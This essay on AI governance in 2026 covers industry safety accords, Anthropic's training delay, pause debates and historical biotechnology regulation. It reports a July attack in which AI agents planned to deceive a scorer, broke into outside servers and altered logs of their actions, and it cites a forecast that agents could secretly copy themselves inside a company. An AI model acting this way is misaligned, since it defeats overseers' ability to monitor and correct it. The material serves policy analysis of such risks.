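Trump thought fears about AI were overblown. He agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A few days later he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies will monitor their models, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire outside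 auditors, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. They also promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems.

The companies accepted that laws might eventually make sense, but the accord created none. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Officials left voluntary guidance on DNA screening unchanged for thirteen years, which gives some reason to side with Amodei.

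On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision, so it was a small example of precaution. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones.

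The same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI ability. OpenAI's leaders still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They were asking other companies to agree to limits in the future but had not yet stopped at one themselves.

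### Amodei's case for slowing now and not in 2023

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had waited. He writes that slowing AI development "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control more powerful systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

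Amodei is both describing and following the waiting strategy. He pursued the benefits of AI while he thought restrictions would achieve little, and he called for restrictions once the danger was salient to him and other company leaders. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the July attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave.

Amodei's argument depends on how much people can learn during a pause, as option value does in Fisher's account. The usual case for waiting depends instead on the danger having been small in 2023 or the benefits having been large. The July attack supports Amodei because it gave investigators evidence that no model from 2023 could have provided. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents dividing up work, taking on each other's goals and planning to deceive a scorer.

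But safety research is only one of the things that take time. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors, write rules for reporting incidents and work out with China how each country could check what the other was doing. Hardly any of this requires studying an advanced model. Three years later, the employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development. OpenAI's slow reaction in July was also partly an organisational failure, because one team knew something important that the leaders handling the outage did not understand. Companies could already fix problems like that in 2023.

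Amodei could reply that none of these things required a pause, and that governments might have wasted one. But he runs a company that profits from selling AI, so his view in 2023 was convenient for him. That doesn't make it wrong, and the slowdown he now proposes would hurt Anthropic, though less if its competitors had to slow down too.

In the September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the time to prepare runs out between March and September 2027. On 30 November, when between a fifth and two-fifths of that time had passed, he offered "an early outline" of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators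 roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and would govern the pace of development more generally.

Major laws usually take years, so by Amodei's estimate ordinary legislation would come too late. He may have been right that 2023 was too early to slow down, but waiting until 2026 may still have left too little time to do it.

### Whether to pause now or later

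A few weeks before the attack, Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 study of Asilomar, argued for pausing AI development as soon as possible. Many people who favour a pause want to save it for later. They expect that better models will be able to help with safety research by then, and that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing. Some also fear a backlash if development stops and no disaster seems to have been close.

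Grace doubts most of this. Governments and companies would need time to arrange a pause, and AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. She thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because people would have built the necessary institutions and seen that stopping was possible. Since nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, anyone who waits to be sure will probably start too late.

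A simple comparison helps to locate the disagreement. Let *v*₁ be the value of a month's pause now and *v*₂ the value of a month's pause later. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the chances that people manage to pause in time to prevent serious harm if they try now or later. Someone who could try only once should wait if

*v*₂ × *s*₂ > *v*₁ × *s*₁.

If researchers could learn twice as much from next year's models, waiting would be better unless the chance of pausing in time fell by more than half. Amodei argues mainly that *v* was small in 2023, and Grace mainly that *s* falls as people wait. She also rejects the assumption that we can try only once, because she thinks pausing now would raise the chance of pausing again.

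Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, gives another reason to expect *s* to fall. She thinks the attack may be the last clear warning before serious harm. The agents tried to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. With a different aim, they could easily have been more careful, and later agents may be better at hiding what they do. Companies might also fix the visible problems without fixing their cause. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She thinks they could then gradually gain control of the company's work.

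Cotra's forecast is too recent to check. Smaller warnings have continued. OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites in September, and Anthropic and Meta have reported their own cases. But Cotra argues that agents will hide the most serious incidents, and minor disclosures don't refute that. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would provide better evidence if they looked for hidden activity and could publish their findings.

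The attack has already changed some minds. Before it, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, though he wanted governments to prepare to do so. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its problems. He was already worried about AI and knew what he wanted governments to prepare, so his reaction fits Elmore's account of when warnings work.

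People who prefer to wait have several replies to Grace:

- **Governments can act fast.** The June directive took two leading models offline in a day. If another incident frightened officials badly enough, they could order the few largest American companies to stop training and settle the details afterwards. But they would have to notice the danger in time, and the July attack led to no such order.
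- **An early pause may backfire.** If the danger seemed low at the time and the pause achieved little, people might resist a second one. Many people turned against pandemic restrictions after living through them, so having done something once does not always make it easier to repeat. Stopping AI training would disrupt ordinary life much less than a lockdown, though, which makes the comparison with COVID-19 weaker.
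- **Rivals may catch up.** A country or company that pauses alone can afford to do so only for as long as its lead lasts. This matters much less for an international pause, but one of those would probably take a long time to negotiate.

The meaning of "pause now" is also unclear. Governments might limit the size of training runs, forbid companies to use AI for AI research, or stop new releases while letting training continue. Stopping only releases could make things worse, because outside researchers would have fewer chances to examine the models companies use internally. Supporters of a pause also need to say when it would end, as Charo pointed out about the moratorium on gene editing.

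### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in Anthropic's November measures and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued, so most progress toward dangerous capabilities did not stop. The forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher, but even a week would add very little to a lead time of 6 to 12 months.

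The estimate doesn't show that the delay was useless, because Anthropic wanted the time to secure and align one particular model, and six weeks may be enough to make it noticeably safer. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead while barely slowing the arrival of dangerous AI, which illustrates why the July signatories wanted everyone to slow down together.

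The waiting period before companies use new models for AI research looks more effective, because it slows the research that is speeding up AI progress. Lifland estimates that if companies waited 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests legislating a period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These delays are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

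Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the group would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

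Amodei considers stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. Trump said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and therefore should not slow down, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

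Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of being among the leaders so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Spreading Anthropic's practices may justify that acceleration if they are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are still "woefully inadequate". If so, the strategy gives the whole industry less time without making it safe.

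## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

In September 2026, Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to do enormous damage. Governments have rarely restricted a dangerous biotechnology that quickly. The first binding rule against a danger typically came about two years after the danger became salient beyond the few experts who first noticed it.

"Wider salience" in the table means that the danger had become vivid to the public, to governments or, in some recent cases, to scientists or companies well beyond those first experts. Gaps are differences between calendar years, so a one-year gap may be only a few months long. An asterisk marks a date that people dispute or that depends heavily on judgement.

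| Case | First expert warning | Wider salience | First serious harm | First binding rule | Warning to salience (years) | Salience to rule (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1976 | None known | 1975 | 5 | −1 |
| GM food in Europe | No clear date | 1996* | None found | 1998* | – | 2 |
| Farm antibiotics, Britain | 1951* | 1967* | 1967* | 1971 | 16 | 4 |
| Farm antibiotics, United States | 1951* | 1972* | By 1990* | 2017 | 21 | 45 |
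| High-dose gene therapy | 1998 | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| Leukaemia after gene therapy | No clear date | 2002 | 2002 | 2003 | – | 1 |
| Edited embryos | 2015 | 2018* | Unknown | 2021* | 3 | 3 |
| Influenza of 1977 | 1976 | 2009* | 1977* | None known | 33 | – |
| Smallpox in British laboratories | 1973* | 1978 | 1973* | 1981 | 5 | 3 |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | 2012* | Disputed | 2014* | 1 | 2 |
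| Synthetic DNA | 2002 | 2006* | None known | 2026* | 4 | 20 |
| Mirror life | 1992* | 2024 | None | 2026 | 32 | 2 |
| AI and biological weapons | By 2023* | 2025* | None known | None that limits models | 2 | – |
| AI agents | By 2023* | 2026 | None known | None in force* | 3 | – |

Some of these dates are open to question. Nobody traced the infant deaths of 1967 to a farm, and estimates of deaths from the 1977 influenza vary widely. The EU's halt on GM crops had no legal basis. The 2014 rule on gain-of-function research only paused some funding, and an outright ban came twelve years later. AI agents have no rule in force because the US government revoked its June 2026 directive after 18 days.

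In the biotechnology cases, expert warnings usually took longer to gain wider attention than governments then took to respond. The median gap was five years from warning to wider salience and two years from salience to a rule, though a few delays were far longer. A first rule can also be weak, as with Britain's 1971 ban on some growth promoters, which reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance.

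Serious harm came before the rule in all five rows that give dates for both. This count exaggerates how often rules follow harm, because a case where an early rule prevented serious harm would have no harm date and would not be counted.

### Which features went with timely action

Suppose we call a response timely if a binding rule arrived within three years of wider salience. Eight of the twelve biotechnology rows then qualify. The exceptions are the two rows on farm antibiotics, the 1977 influenza and synthetic DNA. (A timely rule isn't always a useful one, as the halt on GM crops showed.)

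Researchers warned of the risks in nearly every case, including all the slow ones, so expert warnings alone don't explain much. Warnings helped most when the experts could stop the dangerous work themselves, as with recombinant DNA and mirror life.

A prepared response seems to matter more, especially where some agency already had power over the people involved. The FDA suspended the Penn trials within four months of Jesse Gelsinger's death, and the NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules through its grants. By contrast, British officials in the 1960s had no legal power to stop the calf dealer whose animals were spreading resistant *Salmonella*. Synthetic DNA is a counterexample, because a binding rule took twenty years even though suppliers had screening software, an advisory board had recommended the rule, and the government paid for much of the research.

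Clear attribution helped bring about rules once people had been hurt. Investigators knew what had killed Gelsinger and Janet Parker, and rules followed both deaths. No known rule followed the 1977 influenza, whose origin was less clear. But governments sometimes act on doubtful attribution. The infant deaths in Teesside prompted British ministers to act although nobody knew where the bacteria had come from, and laboratory accidents led to the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding although none of them involved that research.

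Agreement on mirror life was easier to reach because few actors were involved and little money was at stake. But one person can defy a small field, as He Jiankui did, and low financial stakes are neither necessary nor sufficient for quick regulation. The FDA restricted Elevidys within eight months of the first disclosed death, although a company was selling it. DNA suppliers waited decades for regulation, even though they wanted it.

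Limits on the harm seem to have made delay survivable without making anyone act faster. Doctors learned from the few children who developed leukaemia and redesigned the treatment. Nobody could count on learning in the same way from the harm a mirror bacterium might cause, yet governments took about as long to respond to both risks.

### What a dozen cases cannot show

Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but there are only twelve biotechnology rows. Recombinant DNA and mirror life both had few actors, low commercial stakes and researchers willing to restrain themselves, so we can't tell which of these mattered most.

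Famous cases are also over-represented. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve kinds of event that influenced debates about regulating a technology. The severity of these events poorly predicted their effect. The Three Mile Island accident did too little harm to measure but reinforced stricter nuclear regulation. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep fed opposition to GM crops, although neither involved GM crops. However, a list of events that became prominent can't show how many similar events passed almost unnoticed. Conclusions about these cases can also become outdated quickly. AI Impacts found that suspicion of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 had led to no significant policy changes. This was true in 2023 but no longer true by July 2026.

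Prevented harms are invisible, and when disasters are rare, a period without one is weak evidence of safety. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If such attacks happen at random about once every 40 years, the chance of three years without one is about 93 percent. If AI doubled the rate, it would still be 86 percent. The absence of an AI-assisted attack so far is therefore very little evidence about whether safeguards work or are needed.

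The benefits lost to caution are just as hard to see. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many a vaccine would have saved, so the ban never became a famous example of excessive caution.

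Finally, the date chosen for when a risk became salient can determine the result. If the danger of synthetic DNA became salient in 2022, when federal attention rose sharply, the response took four years instead of 20. If edited embryos became salient with the uproar of 2015, China took six years instead of three to make implanting them a specific crime. If farm antibiotics became salient around 1960, when British officials heard evidence about them, the British response took eleven years. Historians also tend to date salience from the event that finally produced action, which biases the result by making the response look quick and leaving out the delay before that event.

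### Where AI differs

The clearest difference is speed. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. If the danger doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in the two years it typically takes to make a first rule. A two-year delay matters much less for antibiotic resistance, which has built up over decades.

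Commercial stakes also make restriction harder. As Lotz notes, Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, and its new shareholders may dislike delays. The scientists who gave up work on mirror cells did not face this pressure. Companies can still want a rule that binds their competitors, as the DNA suppliers did.

Regulators could ban antibiotic growth promoters and leave hospital antibiotics alone, but one AI model may write both honest marketing emails and fraudulent ones, which makes its harmful uses harder to restrict separately. But because AI has so many uses, it will also produce many small failures to learn from, provided that people can trace them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts self-driving cars with social media. When a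 car crashes, people usually know whose product failed, and the company suffers for it. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Harms from AI will be easy to trace in some uses and hard to trace in others.

Frontier AI is easier to control than farm antibiotics because a few companies train the most capable models, in data centres that are hard to hide. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. So a rule for a fixed level of ability will reach more and smaller developers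 each year, though a rule for the leading models may keep applying to only a few firms. Foreign competitors are also close behind. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Software can be easier or much harder to recall than an organism. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026, whereas nobody could have recalled the 1977 influenza. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, nobody can collect all the copies. Waiting is therefore safer while the developer controls the only copy.

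AI systems may also hide their faults. Some of the agents in the July attack tried to alter the records of their actions, whereas bacteria don't grow differently when someone is testing their safety. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, finds that antibiotic resistance gave people more reliable feedback than AI risk does. Waiting is therefore less suited to AI, and even with the better feedback on antibiotic resistance, governments took decades to restrict growth promoters. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, partly because developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

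The best argument for continuing to develop AI is that it also helps with defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), points out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer. Growth promoters offered no comparable protection against resistant bacteria. But finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are often poorly defended.

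### Is biology a bad analogy?

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences between the two risks are more compelling than the similarities. He says pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could do harm through computers, political systems, infrastructure and much else. Health agencies also have mandatory disease reporting and tested ways to fight outbreaks. AI had almost nothing comparable when Manheim wrote. Laws in California, New York and the EU have since begun to fill part of that gap by prompting developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

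Commenters replied that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. One argued more generally that a difference matters only if it undermines the specific claim the comparison is meant to support.

That seems right, and it limits Manheim's objection. Knowing how viruses spread won't help anyone predict what an AI agent will do, but the biotechnology cases are mainly evidence about how people behave, such as how long officials take to act or whether researchers report bad news about their own work. There is little reason to expect officials to act faster, or companies to be more candid, when the danger comes from software. If Manheim is right that AI has more ways to do harm and fewer established defences, the slow responses in biology are even less reassuring for AI.

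The comparison between biology and AI is weakest where their institutions differ. For example, no AI regulator has the FDA's long experience of stopping trials, so the quick responses in gene therapy may be a poor guide to AI. But biology once lacked these institutions too, and several of them grew out of the cases in the table.

### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the history of technology. They think AI will change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did, and that governments should prioritize resilience over early restriction. Building resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. This is more active than waiting until risks become salient, but it leaves AI development mostly alone.

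They argue that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. If developers block every request that might be harmful, they also block a great deal of useful work, and an attacker can still split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences because they act at later stages of an attack. For biological weapons, the better defences include screening DNA orders and controlling dangerous materials.

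They also argue that nonproliferation, or limiting who can build powerful AI, would fail in the long run. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. A society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would have little protection once somebody leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one. In their later essay, they estimate that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

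Bernardi and colleagues also expect controls on AI models to weaken as the number of developers grows, but they draw the more moderate conclusion that society should adapt while keeping those controls. Companies can make an attack harder to attempt, less likely to succeed or less damaging if it succeeds.

Antibiotic resistance supports the case for resilience. Vaccines, cleaner water and better hospitals have prevented far more deaths from resistant infections than a ban on growth promoters could have. These measures work however the bacteria became resistant, so nobody has to settle how much farms contribute to resistance before using them.

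Mirror life is the opposite case. The scientists who studied it saw little realistic prospect of preventing large and irreversible harm once mirror bacteria were loose, so resilience would come too late. Resilience can also be slow to build. The United States took twenty years to require screening of DNA orders, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience, and that attackers can do harm with AI even while businesses are slow to adopt it. If so, gradual adoption doesn't guarantee that defenders will have enough time.

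The July attack is a problem for another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect badly behaved systems to fail tests in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusts them with important decisions, and obvious misbehaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign." OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the test let them break into another company's servers, and OpenAI had resumed testing after earlier trouble. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, the damage was small and OpenAI then paused training. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that AI's effects may arrive gradually only at first. We can't tell from a gradual start whether the danger will keep growing at a manageable pace.

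Liability might cover some of what resilience leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it better suited to AI than precaution, but warn that causes may be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits may discourage innovation. Amodei wants existing liability to continue alongside new regulation, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit merely by obeying an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. The biotechnology cases suggest that liability would work best when harm can be traced to its source. Gelsinger's death led to a settlement because investigators knew which trial had killed him, whereas a patient with a resistant infection can rarely tell which farm to sue.

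### Between waiting and stopping

Governments could set the conditions for a pause in advance, instead of waiting for a disaster or stopping AI altogether. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would have developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and other developers would pause related work. They could resume after putting precautions in place and meeting predefined safety standards. Companies may accept this more readily than an immediate pause because they wouldn't have to give up anything yet.

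The trigger could be a level of AI ability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level is developed in a country or worldwide. *AI breakout time* proposes a safety margin like the one in the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. If danger doubles every six months, a one-year margin means stopping at a quarter of the dangerous level. But AI developers have struggled to tell which side of a threshold their models are on, whereas inspectors can measure enriched uranium.

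According to the FDA, the researchers in Gelsinger's trial ignored the trigger for stopping in their own plan. A trigger therefore needs someone outside the company who can see the results and enforce a stop. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but his essay leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

**Reversible limits** suit a danger that people may be overestimating. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). A company can lift such a limit once defenders have had time to prepare, or extend it. Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend its six-week training delay if necessary.

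The recombinant DNA rules support this approach, since the NIH loosened them when the evidence changed, but the revision was slow because the original rules had no procedure for it. Europe's restrictions on GM crops lasted much longer because a few governments could block approvals. An AI limit should therefore have a review date and a default if the reviewers can't agree. Choosing the default is hard because automatic expiry gives companies a reason to delay the review, while with automatic renewal a limit based on a false alarm may stay in place for decades.

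Governments could establish powers to halt AI development before they need them. Amodei wants the US government to be able to pause work on advanced AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly for building up governments' ability to act, because nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do or how best to manage its risks.

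The FDA's suspension of the Penn trials and the response to Chernobyl both support preparing such powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed when the reactor exploded in 1986, and within five months countries had agreed on two treaties, one on giving notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. By contrast, after He Jiankui edited embryos, Chinese prosecutors had to use a general law against illegal medical practice.

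The main objection to a power to halt AI is that governments may abuse it or use it too readily. Narayanan and Kapoor are most suspicious of interventions that act on anticipated harm, burden companies that did not cause the harm directly, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June 2026 directive arguably did all three. But that risk is partly a reason to pass a law in advance, because the law could limit how long a halt lasts, let companies appeal and require officials to give their evidence. Without such a law, frightened officials will probably use whatever powers they already have, as they did in June.

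Rules that produce evidence have the widest support. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to report harmful incidents and whistleblowers and outside researchers to have legal protection. They note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists chose to cover. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. They may find problems that never reach the news.

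The long American study of gain-of-function research could not estimate the probability of a disaster because accident records were poor, which shows why reporting rules are useful. But a duty to report is not enough if nobody checks compliance, and before Gelsinger's death gene therapy researchers had failed to report most serious adverse events promptly. Officials can also fail to act on good evidence. American officials had a report on farm antibiotics in 1972 but did not restrict growth promoters until 2017, so an AI reporting law should specify who has to respond to the reports and by when.
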